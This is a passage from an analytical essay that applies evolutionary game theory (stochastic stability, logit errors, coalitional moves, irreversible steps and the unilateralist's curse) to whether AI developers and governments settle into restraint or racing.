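The bound can overstate the wait when play can settle at an intermediate equilibrium. Suppose the direct move from equilibrium A to equilibrium C takes six simultaneous errors. At an error rate of 1%, the wait is about 100⁶, or a trillion, periods. Now suppose there is also an equilibrium B that is three errors from A and three errors from C. Play can reach B after about a million periods and stay there until three more errors move it to C, which takes about another million. The route through B also takes six errors,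 but only three have to happen at once.

Ellison's modified coradius accounts for such stops. It adds up the errors along a route and subtracts the radius of each intermediate equilibrium, which here gives 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. A stop helps less if play can easily fall back from it. If one error is enough to send play from B back to A, the modified coradius is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Play still reaches B after about a million periods, but only about one visit in 10,000 leads on to C rather than back to A, so the whole journey takes on the order of ten billion periods.

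AI developers might have stops of this kind. For example, they could agree to hold back on one especially dangerous line of research before agreeing on anything broader. If that limited agreement were stable by itself, it would speed up the move to general restraint. It could also speed up a collapse, because developers could abandon the broader agreement first and the limited one later.

Counting errors works because all errors are equally likely. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, reworks the theorem for errors whose probability depends on what is at stake. An analyst then has to find the most probable route, which may not be the one with the fewest errors. Norman shows that this route still passes through an intermediate equilibrium whenever the two steps together are more probable than the direct move.

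### Fast selection when errors are common

Ellison's circle is fast because few errors are enough. Another way to get fast selection is to have more errors. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, consider a large population in which everyone responds to everyone else. Their players make logit errors, which become rarer as they become more costly. In the running example, if a share *y* of the population is racing, a player who revises chooses racing with probability

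1 / (1 + *e*^(β(1 − 3*y*))),

where β measures how strongly payoffs govern choice. When nobody is racing, this probability is 1/(1 + *e*^β), which Kreindler and Young call the initial error rate.

In this model, a few errors make further errors more likely. Racing lowers a player's payoff by 1 when everyone else restrains, but by only 0.7 when a tenth of the others race, so more players try it. This feedback leads the whole population to race if the initial error rate is high enough, and stops early otherwise. In the running example, the threshold is about 4.3%. At an initial error rate of 5%, half of a very large population is racing after about 13 revisions per player, and 90% after about 15. At 4%, racing spreads to about 9% of the population and stops. Any further spread then depends on chance, and the wait for it grows exponentially with population size.

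Kreindler and Young show that every game of this kind has such a dividing line. Above an initial error rate of about 12%, selection is fast even if one equilibrium is only barely risk dominant. At an initial error rate of about 5%, they put typical waits at 20 to 50 periods, similar to those in models of local interaction. A large population can behave the same way without mistakes if companies differ permanently in how much they gain from racing and an outsider can't see these differences.

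Kreindler and Young's fast-selection result answers the complaint that selection takes too long, but it assumes a different error rate from the 1993 theorems. In those theorems, errors are so rare that both equilibria can last a very long time. In the fast case, errors are so common that widespread restraint cannot last, and a large population can settle only on racing. The prediction therefore depends on the actual error rate. In the running example, a large population abandons restraint quickly at an error rate of 5% but hardly ever at 4%, and nobody has measured the rate for AI companies nearly that precisely.

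Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof give a general test for fast selection. If the share of players using the favoured action is expected to rise by at least a fixed amount per period from every state outside a target set, play reaches that set within a time that doesn't depend on population size. In one of their examples, each player responds to two neighbours and two randomly drawn strangers. Small clusters of the risk-dominant action shrink from the edges and disappear when players make no errors, but when the error rate is above 6.5%, the action keeps becoming more common until most players use it.

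Errors aren't even necessary if players know little about one another. Kreindler and Young discuss a result by Sandholm in which each player sees a small random sample of others. Suppose each company in the running example looks at two rivals. Racing is the best reply if at least one of them races, so a company that revises chooses racing with probability 1 − (1 − *y*)². This is larger than *y*, the share of companies already racing, whenever some companies race and some don't. Racing grows from 1% to 50% of a large population in about five revisions per player. But companies that keep track of all their main rivals would not be acting on samples of two.

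### What networks need

Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) extended the question from circles to networks in general, with players who make logit errors. According to Kreindler and Young's summary, local clusters speed up selection, and networks in which everyone is well connected tend to be slow. In small-world networks, where most links are local but a few reach far away, selection slows as the share of distant links rises. This is because a player considering a new action needs several contacts who already use it, and distant links expose each cluster to outsiders who don't. Distant links have the opposite effect on disease, because they help an infection reach new places.

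These results show how the wait changes with the size of the network as the error rate goes to zero. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, points out that the wait then becomes arbitrarily long, even in networks where it doesn't grow with size, because someone has to make the first error and errors almost never happen. Young's conditions for fast selection in ordinary time are that errors are common enough for the new action to gain a foothold but rare enough for players to stay coordinated on it once it has spread, and that the network contains enclaves, which are groups of limited size whose members deal mostly with one another.

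The theorems in this section mostly assume that each player moves independently, but AI companies can talk to one another, and some may prefer to change course as a group. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, find that when neighbours can change their actions jointly, a network may reach the efficient outcome much sooner or much later than it would otherwise.

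### Noise in the learning itself

Binmore and Samuelson bring their ultralong run, in which history no longer matters, closer to the long run by changing how players learn. Their players, called muddlers, compare their latest payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration level. A muddler whose payoff falls short gives up its current action and usually copies someone chosen at random, so bad luck can make it abandon a good action. Imitation cannot bring back an action that nobody uses, so leaving an equilibrium still requires one outright error. After that, unlucky payoffs and copying alone may move the population out of the equilibrium's basin of attraction.

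This greatly shortens the wait, but it can also reverse the prediction. When risk dominance and payoff dominance conflict, muddlers sometimes end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Weidenholzer reports a similar reversal in a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, in which players meet at random and then copy whoever did best. So someone who uses the theorems to predict a race toward unsafe AI can't also assume the speed of these models, because in the running example a faster process of this kind might select restraint.

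### How many decisions an AI race allows

All these waits are measured in revision opportunities. The number of opportunities in an AI race depends on how much time is left and how often the actors can change course.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence somewhat later, within two to three years, according to *The Free Press Journal* (October 2026). One to three years is therefore a sensible range for a race that ends when such systems arrive. But these forecasts cover only what AI will be able to do, and companies and states may still have choices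 to make afterwards.

The pace of releases suggests how often companies might reconsider. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Test dates are only a rough guide to release dates, but a leading company seems to release a model about every one to three months. At that rate, it would release four to 12 models a year, or between four and 36 before the race ends.

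One can argue that not every release is a new decision between restraint and racing, and that a race contains only a few real decisions. A company that has raised the money, ordered the chips and built the data centres for a large expansion has made its main choice, and the next few models follow from it. Governments decide even less often, because treaties and laws take years. On this view, each actor may have one to three chances to change course.

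The opposite view is that companies choose their pace continually. For every model, they decide how much testing to do, how long to delay release and how much to let the model help build its successor. Rivals can observe some of these decisions and respond. Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. If labs did this voluntarily, each could decide whether to keep or break the arrangement with every new generation, perhaps as many as four to six times a year.

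The table shows the chance that initial restraint survives under both views. It uses the running example's payoffs and a 5% error rate, and all companies move each period to whichever action earned more. Each cell gives the figure for ten companies, then the figure for four.

| Time left | One decision a year | Four a year | Twelve a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 99% / 81% | 95% / 44% | 87% / 9% |
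| Two years | 98% / 66% | 91% / 19% | 76% / under 1% |
| Three years | 97% / 54% | 87% / 9% | 66% / under 1% |

With ten companies, restraint probably outlasts the race in every case. A collapse within twelve decisions would be more likely than not only if each company erred at least about 9% of the time. With four companies, a single error ends restraint, which happens after about five periods on average. The remark by Kandori, Mailath and Rob about small groups therefore matters for a race among four companies, which could reach the predicted outcome within a year or two.

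That result depends heavily on how the four companies respond to the first error. When one of them races, it earns 3, while the three that hold back average 2.67. If they copy the more successful action, everyone races. But a company that holds back would also expect 2.67 from racing against the other three, so it has no reason to switch. If it therefore keeps holding back, it takes two errors to end restraint. The average wait then rises from five periods to about 70, and the chance that restraint lasts through twelve decisions rises from 9% to 84%.

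## Few actors and different kinds of error

There is no agreed list of participants in the AI race, so any count, whether four companies or ten, is a guess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind, and other American firms also train large models. The US and Chinese governments can speed up or slow down the companies in their own countries.

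The number of these actors that can change the outcome alone matters more for the theorems. Any of the three leading companies could end mutual restraint, because the other two would then face a racer about as capable as they are, but none of the three could establish restraint alone. A government has more power to establish it, since an American law could slow all three companies at once, though it would not bind Chinese developers. A developer several months behind could also end restraint if the leaders were worried enough about it catching up. A reasonable count is therefore between two (the two states) and five (those states and the three leading companies). Most of the models of AI races in the first section have two players.

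### Two actors

Suppose two actors have the payoffs of the running example and revise their actions one at a time, in random order. The actor who is revising chooses the best reply to the other's current action with probability 1 − ε and errs with probability ε. Errors are uniform, as in the 1993 theorems.

If both actors restrain and one of them races by mistake, each is equally likely to revise next. If the racer revises, it sees a restrained rival and returns to restraint. If the restrainer revises, it sees a racer and starts to race. A single error therefore ends mutual restraint about half the time. Mutual racing also ends about half the time after one actor restrains by mistake.

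In the long run, the actors spend a share (1 − ε)/2 of the time in each equilibrium and make different choices for the remaining share ε. With a 5% error rate, that is 47.5% for restraint, 47.5% for racing and 5% for differing choices. Moving from either equilibrium to the other takes 2/ε + 2/(1 − ε) revisions on average, or about 42 at this error rate. These formulas don't depend on the payoffs, so the share for restraint would still be 47.5% if the value of mutual restraint rose from 4 to 400. Risk dominance has no effect because each actor watches only one rival and so can see at most one error.

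Kandori, Mailath and Rob used a rule under which players switch to whichever action earned more. With two actors, this rule gives a different answer. A lone racer earns 3 and a lone restrainer earns 0, so after any single error racing is the more successful action. It therefore takes one error to end restraint but two to end racing, so racing wins. This result again does not depend on risk dominance, since it holds whenever a lone racer earns more than the actor it races against.

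As mentioned earlier, racing can have the larger basin in a small group even if restraint is risk dominant. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's first corollary gives the exact condition. In the notation of the running example, a risk-dominant restraint equilibrium has the larger basin only if

*N* > 2(*a* − *d*) / [(*a* − *c*) − (*d* − *b*)].

If *a* rises to 6, for instance, restraint is risk dominant, but the right-hand side is 8. Ten companies would end up at restraint in the long run, but four would end up racing, because in a group of four it takes two errors to end restraint and three to end racing. In the original example, where racing is risk dominant, racing is the long-run outcome at every group size.

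The tie between two actors who choose best replies also depends on their short memories. In Young's adaptive play, players sample past moves, so errors can add up over time even with only one rival, and this breaks the tie in favour of racing. But when the players are two particular companies rather than a changing set of players, one company has to make all the errors that end an equilibrium. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, points out that this is odd, because the player has to keep repeating a mistake that lowers its payoff.

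### Errors that depend on their cost

Payoffs matter again with logit errors, which become rarer as the loss in payoff grows. Under this rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over another is proportional to the difference in their payoffs. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) used it for players who interact with their neighbours on a lattice. Here *k* is the sensitivity to payoffs that the previous section called β.

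An actor whose rival restrains gains *a* − *c* by restraining too, so its odds of doing so are *e*^(*k*(*a* − *c*)) to 1. Over a long run, moves between mutual restraint and the state where only the first actor races must balance. Play therefore spends *e*^(*k*(*a* − *c*)) times as long in mutual restraint as in that mixed state. By the same reasoning, it spends *e*^(*k*(*d* − *b*)) times as long in mutual racing as in the mixed state. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

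time in racing / time in restraint = exp(*k*[(*d* − *b*) − (*a* − *c*)]).

The ratio is above one exactly when racing is risk dominant. In the running example, the bracket is 2 − 1 = 1, so with *k* = 3 the actors spend about 20 (*e*³) times as long racing as restraining. An actor in mutual restraint errs in 4.7% of its revision opportunities, and an actor in mutual racing errs in 0.25%. It takes about 43 revisions on average to get from restraint to racing and about 830 to get back.

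Restraint lasts about as long here as it did with uniform errors of 5%, which gave 42 revisions. Racing lasts much longer, which accounts for the whole difference between a tie under uniform errors and odds of 20 to 1 in favor of racing here. If each actor reconsiders once a month, restraint collapses after a little under two years on average, and racing then continues for about 35 years. An observer who sees only the first two or three years of a race that starts in restraint could hardly tell the two kinds of error apart.

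Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, extends the calculation to any number of players who revise one at a time. Let Δ(*m*) be what a player gains by restraining instead of racing when *m* of the others restrain. With logit errors,

ln(time with all restraining / time with all racing) = *k*[Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*N* − 1)].

With uniform errors, ln((1 − ε)/ε) replaces *k*, and only the sign of each Δ matters. For two players, the sum has one negative and one positive term. These terms cancel under uniform errors, which produces the tie, but under logit errors the result also depends on the size of each Δ.

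In the running example, adding a third company breaks the tie under uniform errors. Each company's best reply is now to race unless both of the others restrain. This gives two negative signs and one positive, so at a 5% error rate the three companies spend 19 times as long racing as restraining. A fourth company can bring the tie back. For any belief threshold strictly between one third and two thirds, four companies produce two signs of each kind and divide their time equally between the equilibria, even if one equilibrium is clearly risk dominant.

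Blume proves that in large populations with random matching, both kinds of error select the risk-dominant equilibrium. So does any other kind that treats the two actions symmetrically, meaning that players err toward racing as often as toward restraint when the payoff loss is the same. Without this symmetry, errors select the risk-dominated equilibrium in some games. The symmetry might well fail for AI companies, because a board has to explain a mistaken slowdown to investors at once but may not have to answer for a mistaken speedup until much later.

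### When one racer is enough

So far, a restrainer's payoff has depended on how many of the others restrain. But if a single developer can cause the disaster that restraint is meant to prevent, the others gain nothing by holding back once it races. This is a weakest-link game, in which each player gets *a* if everyone restrains, and a restrainer gets *b* if anyone else races. A racer gets *c* if all the others restrain and *d* if any of them races too.

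Suppose at least three companies play this game and make uniform errors. If one company races by mistake, every other company's best reply is to race. If one of them revises before the first racer corrects itself, two companies are racing and none has a reason to restrain, so a single error can end restraint. Ending racing takes *N* − 1 errors, because a company wants to restrain only when all the others do. Racing is therefore the long-run outcome whatever the payoffs, as long as both equilibria exist. With four companies and a 5% error rate, moving from restraint to racing takes about 35 revisions on average, and moving back takes about 12,000.

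Under logit errors, the result still depends on the payoffs. Blume's sum now has *N* − 1 terms equal to −(*d* − *b*) and one equal to *a* − *c*, so mutual restraint gets more time if *a* − *c* is larger than (*N* − 1)(*d* − *b*). The table shows which equilibrium gets more time and by what ratio. The logit columns use *k* = 3, first with mutual restraint worth 4, as in the running example, and then with it worth 10.

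| Companies | Uniform errors of 5%, any payoffs | Logit errors, *a* = 4 | Logit errors, *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | Racing, 20 to 1 | Restraint, 3.3 million to 1 |
| 3 | Racing, 19 to 1 | Racing, 8,100 to 1 | Restraint, 8,100 to 1 |
| 4 | Racing, 361 to 1 | Racing, 3.3 million to 1 | Restraint, 20 to 1 |
| 5 | Racing, 6,859 to 1 | Racing, 1.3 billion to 1 | Racing, 20 to 1 |

When three or four companies place a high value on mutual restraint, the two kinds of error select opposite outcomes. An analyst would have to know which kind of error the companies make before using the theorem, even if everyone agreed about the payoffs.

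Logit and uniform errors can also lead to different outcomes outside the weakest-link game. In one of Blume's examples, an action's advantage grows with the square of the share of players who use it. If that action is restraint, and its advantage when everyone restrains is between two and three times its disadvantage when nobody does, a large population ends up restraining under logit errors but racing under uniform errors.

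### Error rates that differ between equilibria

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) lets the error rate depend on what the players are currently doing. Its example is a stag hunt that gives each player 8 in the better equilibrium and 6 in the worse one. A player who tries for the better equilibrium alone gets 0, and the other gets 4. Trying for the better equilibrium is therefore the better choice only if the other player is more than 60% likely to do the same. In a large population, about 40% of the players must err to end the better equilibrium and about 60% to end the worse one, so equal error rates select the worse one.

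Now suppose players err with probability ε in the worse equilibrium and ε^α in the better one. The probability of leaving the better equilibrium is of order ε^(0.4α*N*), and the probability of leaving the worse one is of order ε^(0.6*N*). If α is greater than 0.6/0.4 = 3/2, the better equilibrium is harder to leave, even though its basin is smaller, and it is selected in the long run. If the error rate is 1% in the worse equilibrium, for example, it must be below 0.1% in the better one for this to happen.

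Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, for any long-run outcome the process could have without errors, there are error rates that all go to zero and make the process with errors approach that outcome. Suitable rates can therefore select any strict equilibrium, or any mixture of several. The 1993 theorems single out particular equilibria only because they restrict how error rates vary.

Differences in error rates change which equilibria are stochastically stable only if the rates shrink at different speeds. If errors are ten times as common in one equilibrium as in the other, and stay ten times as common as both rates go to zero, the same equilibria remain stochastically stable. When the rates are fixed, however, such a difference can affect how much time companies spend in each equilibrium. In the running example, ten companies that adjust as in the previous section and err 5% of the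 time while racing would spend more time in restraint than in racing only if they erred less than about once in 4,200 decisions while restrained. Two companies that choose best replies spend more time in whichever equilibrium has the lower error rate, however small the difference. If they err 2% of the time when the other restrains and 5% when it races, they spend about two and a half times as long in restraint as in racing.

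There are reasons to expect error rates to differ. If errors are experiments, players have little reason to make them when everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, and more reason when they hope to reach something better. Players may also experiment less as they gain experience. Miscalculations should be more common in complicated situations. Bergin and Lipman don't claim that any of these patterns is right, but they conclude that assuming equal error rates is unjustified without an explanation of why errors happen.

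### The reply that costly mistakes are rarer

van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supply such an account. Their players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, but care is costly and they can never rule mistakes out. They therefore take more care when more is at stake. In a symmetric stag hunt, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a mistake costs more, so it also has the rarer mistakes. Its basin is both larger and harder to leave.

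Under one of van Damme and Weibull's cost functions, the best error rate is δ/(δ + *l*), where *l* is the payoff a player loses by making a mistake and δ measures how burdensome care is. With δ = 0.05, players in the running example err 4.8% of the time in mutual restraint, where a mistake lowers their payoff by 1, and 2.4% of the time in mutual racing, where it lowers their payoff by 2. As care becomes less burdensome, both rates go to zero but their ratio stays close to two. The 1993 results still hold because the rates shrink at the same speed, and van Damme and Weibull show that this is true for a wide class of cost functions.

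The reply restores less when there are only two actors. If they revise one at a time and their error rates follow this formula, they race for exactly twice as long as they restrain, however small δ becomes, so they would still spend about a third of an endless race in restraint. Logit errors gave odds of 20 to 1 with the same payoffs because their rate falls exponentially as the payoff lost by an error grows.

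*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result depends on players setting their error rates by how much they would lose from a mistake, rather than on the effort that care takes. Players who set their error rates by how well they were doing, like Bergin and Lipman's experimenters, would err less in mutual restraint, where each gets 4, than in mutual racing, where each gets 2. Both kinds of behaviour are plausible in an AI company. An engineer might accidentally breach a safety commitment, which is a mistake in van Damme and Weibull's sense, and a new chief executive might experiment with a slower pace because racing has gone badly.

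In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille finds that letting error rates depend on losses does not change which equilibrium is selected in symmetric games with two actions, but can change it when the players' payoffs differ. In an AI race, a company and a state, or a leader and a laggard, are unlikely to lose the same amount from the same mistake.

### Copying whoever does well

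Copying can also reverse the prediction. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), players meet in random pairs and then move toward the action with the higher average payoff in the games just played. As errors become rare, the payoff-dominant equilibrium wins fairly quickly.

Suppose twelve racing companies pair off at random, and two of them try restraint by mistake. If these two happen to meet, each earns 4 while the racers earn 2, and the others copy restraint. Two errors and a lucky pairing are enough to spread restraint, however many companies there are. Ending restraint takes more errors. If all twelve companies start with restraint and two race by mistake, each meeting a restrainer, the two racers earn 3 each, but the ten restrainers still average 3.2. A third racer is needed to bring the restrainers' average below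 3.

With four companies, the outcome is the opposite. As in the previous section, a single racer earns more on average than each of the other three, so one error ends restraint, while ending racing still takes two. In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz proves that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in this model if the number of players is below (2*a* − *c* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*), which is 5 in the running example. The paper also shows that if players revise one at a time and the error rate stays fixed, a large enough population again spends most of its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

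Random pairing doesn't describe AI companies well, because each company faces all its rivals at once. Two companies that both hold back can do better than the rest only if they keep most of the benefit, as they might if they shared safety research that made their products more reliable. If the benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, the companies that keep racing gain from it too.

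A selection result can hold even when the actors learn in different ways. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) allows some players to choose best replies, others to imitate and others to act in groups. If each rule on its own satisfies a condition that favours the same action, any mixture of the rules selects that action. In the running example, the rules would favour different actions if some companies chose best replies and others moved jointly to whatever was best for all of them, so this result would not apply.

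### Rivals who see each other's next move

Young's defence of short-sighted replies applies to large populations, and even patience doesn't help restraint there. Blume (1995) finds that patient players do not bring about the payoff-dominant equilibrium. If they are patient enough, the basin of attraction of the risk-dominant equilibrium grows until it covers every state.

With two rivals who respond to each other, foresight can work in the other direction. Suppose both race, and one considers switching to restraint, expecting the other to follow in the next period. It loses 2 now, getting 0 instead of 2, but gains 2 in every later period, getting 4 instead of 2. The switch is worthwhile if a payoff in the next period is worth more than half as much as the same payoff now. A patient player would therefore deliberately make a move that a short-sighted player would call an error.

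The calculation assumes that the rival has stag-hunt payoffs and notices the change. If the rival keeps racing, the first company loses 2 each period until it resumes racing too. A weakest-link game with four companies is harder still, because one company's restraint doesn't change anyone else's immediate best reply. A second and a third would have to make the same sacrifice before the fourth had any reason to follow.

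Actors are also less likely to err independently when there are few of them. In the previous section, ten racing companies with independent errors took about 600 million periods to stop racing. Suppose there is also an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per period that makes all ten restrain, such as a serious accident that frightens every board and government. The average wait falls to about 1,000 periods. Rumours of a rival's breakthrough could likewise end restraint everywhere at once. When such events are possible, their frequency can matter far more than the number of separate errors each equilibrium can withstand. Binmore and Samuelson noted that it would be interesting to study shocks that affect many players together, but their model treats each player's shocks as independent.

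### Moving together by agreement

Companies can also choose together to stop racing. In the models so far, a switch to restraint by two players counts as two independent errors, even though it benefits both. In Newton's coalitional stochastic stability, it counts as a single event. At each step, a group of players may jointly change their actions if none of them does worse. As all departures from ordinary best replies become rare, joint moves by small groups remain far more likely than those by large groups, and any such joint move remains far more likely than an individual error.

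For two players with two actions each, this selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one equilibrium is better for both. In the running example, two racing companies can jointly switch to restraint and each gain 2, but no joint move away from restraint benefits them. Risk dominance determines the selection only if neither equilibrium is better for both.

That result assumes that agreements are far more common than errors. Newton also works out how common agreements need to be when players sample past play as in Young's model. Suppose joint moves have probability ε^λ, where ε is the error rate. In the running example, errors must fill a third of a sample to end restraint and two thirds to end racing, so restraint wins only if λ is at most ½. With an error rate of 1%, the companies would have to make a joint move at least 10% of the time.

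The requirement is weaker for two actors who respond only to each other's current action. If a joint switch out of racing is as likely as an error at each revision, restraint occurs roughly three quarters of the time.

Newton thinks independent errors are more realistic in large populations, and joint moves are more realistic in small ones with good communication. By that standard, a few AI companies whose leaders know one another are closer to the second case. But a joint move would require them to actually change course together. Exchanging promises is not enough because, as explained in the first section, an actor that intends to race also has good reason to promise restraint.

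Agreements within part of a group can also make everyone worse off. In one of Newton's examples, three players each get 4 in the best equilibrium. Two of them can switch together and get 5 each, leaving the third with nothing. The third then responds in its own interest, and all three end up with 3. Returning to the best equilibrium requires all three to agree, which is less likely than two agreeing, so the process selects the worse outcome. Two companies that agreed to pool their chips and pull ahead of a third could start a similar sequence.

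In the weakest-link game, a group that leaves out any player can neither gain by abandoning restraint nor restore it after a collapse. With four companies and uniform errors of 5%, restraint lasts about 35 revisions, or about nine decisions by each company. For restraint to hold more than about half the time, all four would have to reach a new agreement within about 35 revisions of each collapse. If each company reconsidered its pace four times a year, they would have a little over two years to do so.

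## What irreversible moves do to long-run selection

In the models so far, companies that have slid into racing can always return to restraint, by error or by agreement, though this may take millions of periods. The long-run theorems depend on this because they compare how hard it is to leave each equilibrium. If an AI race includes irreversible steps, there may be at least one equilibrium that the companies cannot leave.

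An absorbing state is one that play can enter but never leave. The earlier formula for long-run shares compares the chance of going from racing to restraint with the chance of going from restraint to racing. If only racing is absorbing, the first chance is zero, so restraint's long-run share is zero whatever the payoffs. If both equilibria are absorbing, both chances are zero and their ratio is undefined. Play then ends up in one of them for good, and an observer can't work out which from a long-run average.

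The useful quantity is then a hitting probability, the chance that play reaches a particular absorbing state before another, or before the race ends. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume 1993) calculates this probability for players on a grid who respond to their four neighbours and never err. Suppose mutual restraint in the running example is worth 10 instead of 4, and every player on the grid except one is racing. The belief threshold falls to 2/9, so a player restrains if at least one neighbour does.

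The outcome depends on whether the lone restrainer or one of its four neighbours revises first. If a neighbour does, it switches to restraint, the two support each other, and restraint spreads across the grid. If the lone restrainer does, it sees four racers and joins them, and everyone races forever. The chance that restraint wins is therefore 4/5, or 24/25 if the game starts with two restrainers who share no neighbours. Restraint is strongly risk dominant in this game, but its chance of winning still depends on how many players start with it.

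### Five actors with ten decisions each

Suppose five actors, such as the three leading companies and the two states, each make ten decisions before the race ends, which is within the range of four to 36 estimated earlier. They all start out restrained, but each decision carries a 2% chance of an irreversible step that commits everyone to racing. The probability that restraint survives all 50 decisions is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

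This calculation doesn't use the payoffs. Suppose mutual restraint is again worth 10, which makes it both payoff dominant and risk dominant. If the five actors chose best replies and could undo their errors, one error could end racing, but it would take at least four errors to end restraint. If errors were rare, the actors would then restrain for nearly all of an endless run. With the irreversible step, they still have a 64% chance of ending in racing. Payoffs could matter only by changing the 2%, for example if actors with more at stake took more care.

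The result is sensitive to that rate. Restraint survives with probability 61% if the rate is 1% per decision, and 8% if it is 5%. Uncertainty about the rate also matters. If an analyst thinks the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the average rate is still 2%, but the chance that restraint survives is the average of 100% and 13%, or about 56%.

In an endless race, any constant chance of an irreversible step in each round would eventually end restraint, but restraint might last if that chance falls over time. If the five actors together have a 10% chance of taking such a step in the first round, and this chance halves every round, restraint has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Similarly, Blume notes that the long-run analysis holds if the noise fades slowly enough but fails if it disappears quickly.

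### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic appears in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All members want to take it only if it serves the common good, but each estimates its value with some random error. If each member has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* members does so is

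1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a step has a true value of −1, and each member of a group estimates that value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step beneficial. Because any member can act alone, a group of four takes the step about half the time, and a group of five takes it 58% of the time. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even though the average may be quite accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and point out that it is worse when the step is irreversible. In 1859, for instance, one wealthy grazier brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

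The calculation for the five actors uses *p* = 0.02 and *N* = 50, but the errors in the curse are honest misjudgements rather than slips, experiments or selfish acts, so there may be fewer than 50 independent chances of error. An accident-prone company has a new chance of an accident at every decision, whereas a company that has judged a step, rightly or wrongly, may hold the same opinion at all ten decisions. If each of the five actors forms its opinion once and keeps it, restraint survives with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%. The figure of 36% is right only if the 50 decisions are independent chances of error, perhaps because each new model raises new questions.

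To reduce these errors, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their reasoning or set a higher bar for acting alone. If the true values of possible steps also follow a standard normal distribution, a group of four does best when each member acts only on an estimate above 1, rather than above zero. With this higher bar, the chance that someone takes a step with a true value of −1 falls from about 50% to about 9%. A higher bar would not stop an actor that races because it expects to gain at the others' expense.

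The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record doesn't support the case against acting alone, and says that the 2016 paper concedes this. That is a reason to doubt that unilateral steps are usually harmful. But a larger group is still more likely to contain someone who takes the step, whether the step is good or bad.

### When restraint is what locks in

Now suppose the irreversible move is from racing to restraint. The five actors start out racing, with the original payoffs, and each decision has a 2% chance of committing all of them to restraint. The probability that they reach restraint within the 50 decisions is 64%, even though racing is risk dominant.

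This mirror case is less realistic than the first, because no single actor can commit the others to restraint. If all five have to agree in the same round, and each is willing with an independent probability of 20%, the chance of agreement is 0.2⁵ per round, or about 0.3% over ten rounds. If signatures stay valid while the others decide, each actor has an 89% chance of signing within ten rounds, and the chance that all five sign is 57%. An agreement that takes effect only when the last party signs works like this. It also protects the early signers, who don't have to hold back alone while they wait.

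The curse works in reverse for agreements that need everyone's consent, because the outcome depends on the most pessimistic actor rather than, as with a dangerous step, the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of a treaty that every signatory must ratify and a resolution that any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto. Suppose a binding agreement on AI would be good for everyone, but each of five actors independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise and never reconsiders. The probability that all five accept it is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

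Both equilibria can also be absorbing. Suppose that, while the race remains open, each decision has a 2% chance of locking in racing and a 1% chance of completing a binding agreement. After 50 decisions, there is a 52% chance that racing has locked in, a 26% chance that restraint has, and a 22% chance that the race is still open. With more time, the open cases would also split two to one, because the ratio depends on the two lock-in rates and not on the size of the basins of attraction.

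### Noise that settles for good

Play can also settle permanently without any dramatic step, because of how players learn. In *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, Fudenberg and Harris (1992) added random payoff shocks to the replicator dynamic, the process that Foster and Young had studied. Each shock affects everyone using a given action at once. Cabrales (2000) extended the model to more players and actions in *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, and gave changes in demand and in the legal system as examples of such shocks.

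Copying can't bring back an action that has disappeared, as with Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers. In Cabrales's version, such an action returns only through mutation, meaning that newcomers try an action at random. Fudenberg and Harris's process has a single long-run distribution with mutation, but may not have one without it. As mutations and shocks become small, the distribution with mutation concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

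Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, analyse the version without mutation. If each action is still the best reply to itself after a correction for the size of the shocks, the population moves ever closer to using only one action, which could be either of the two.

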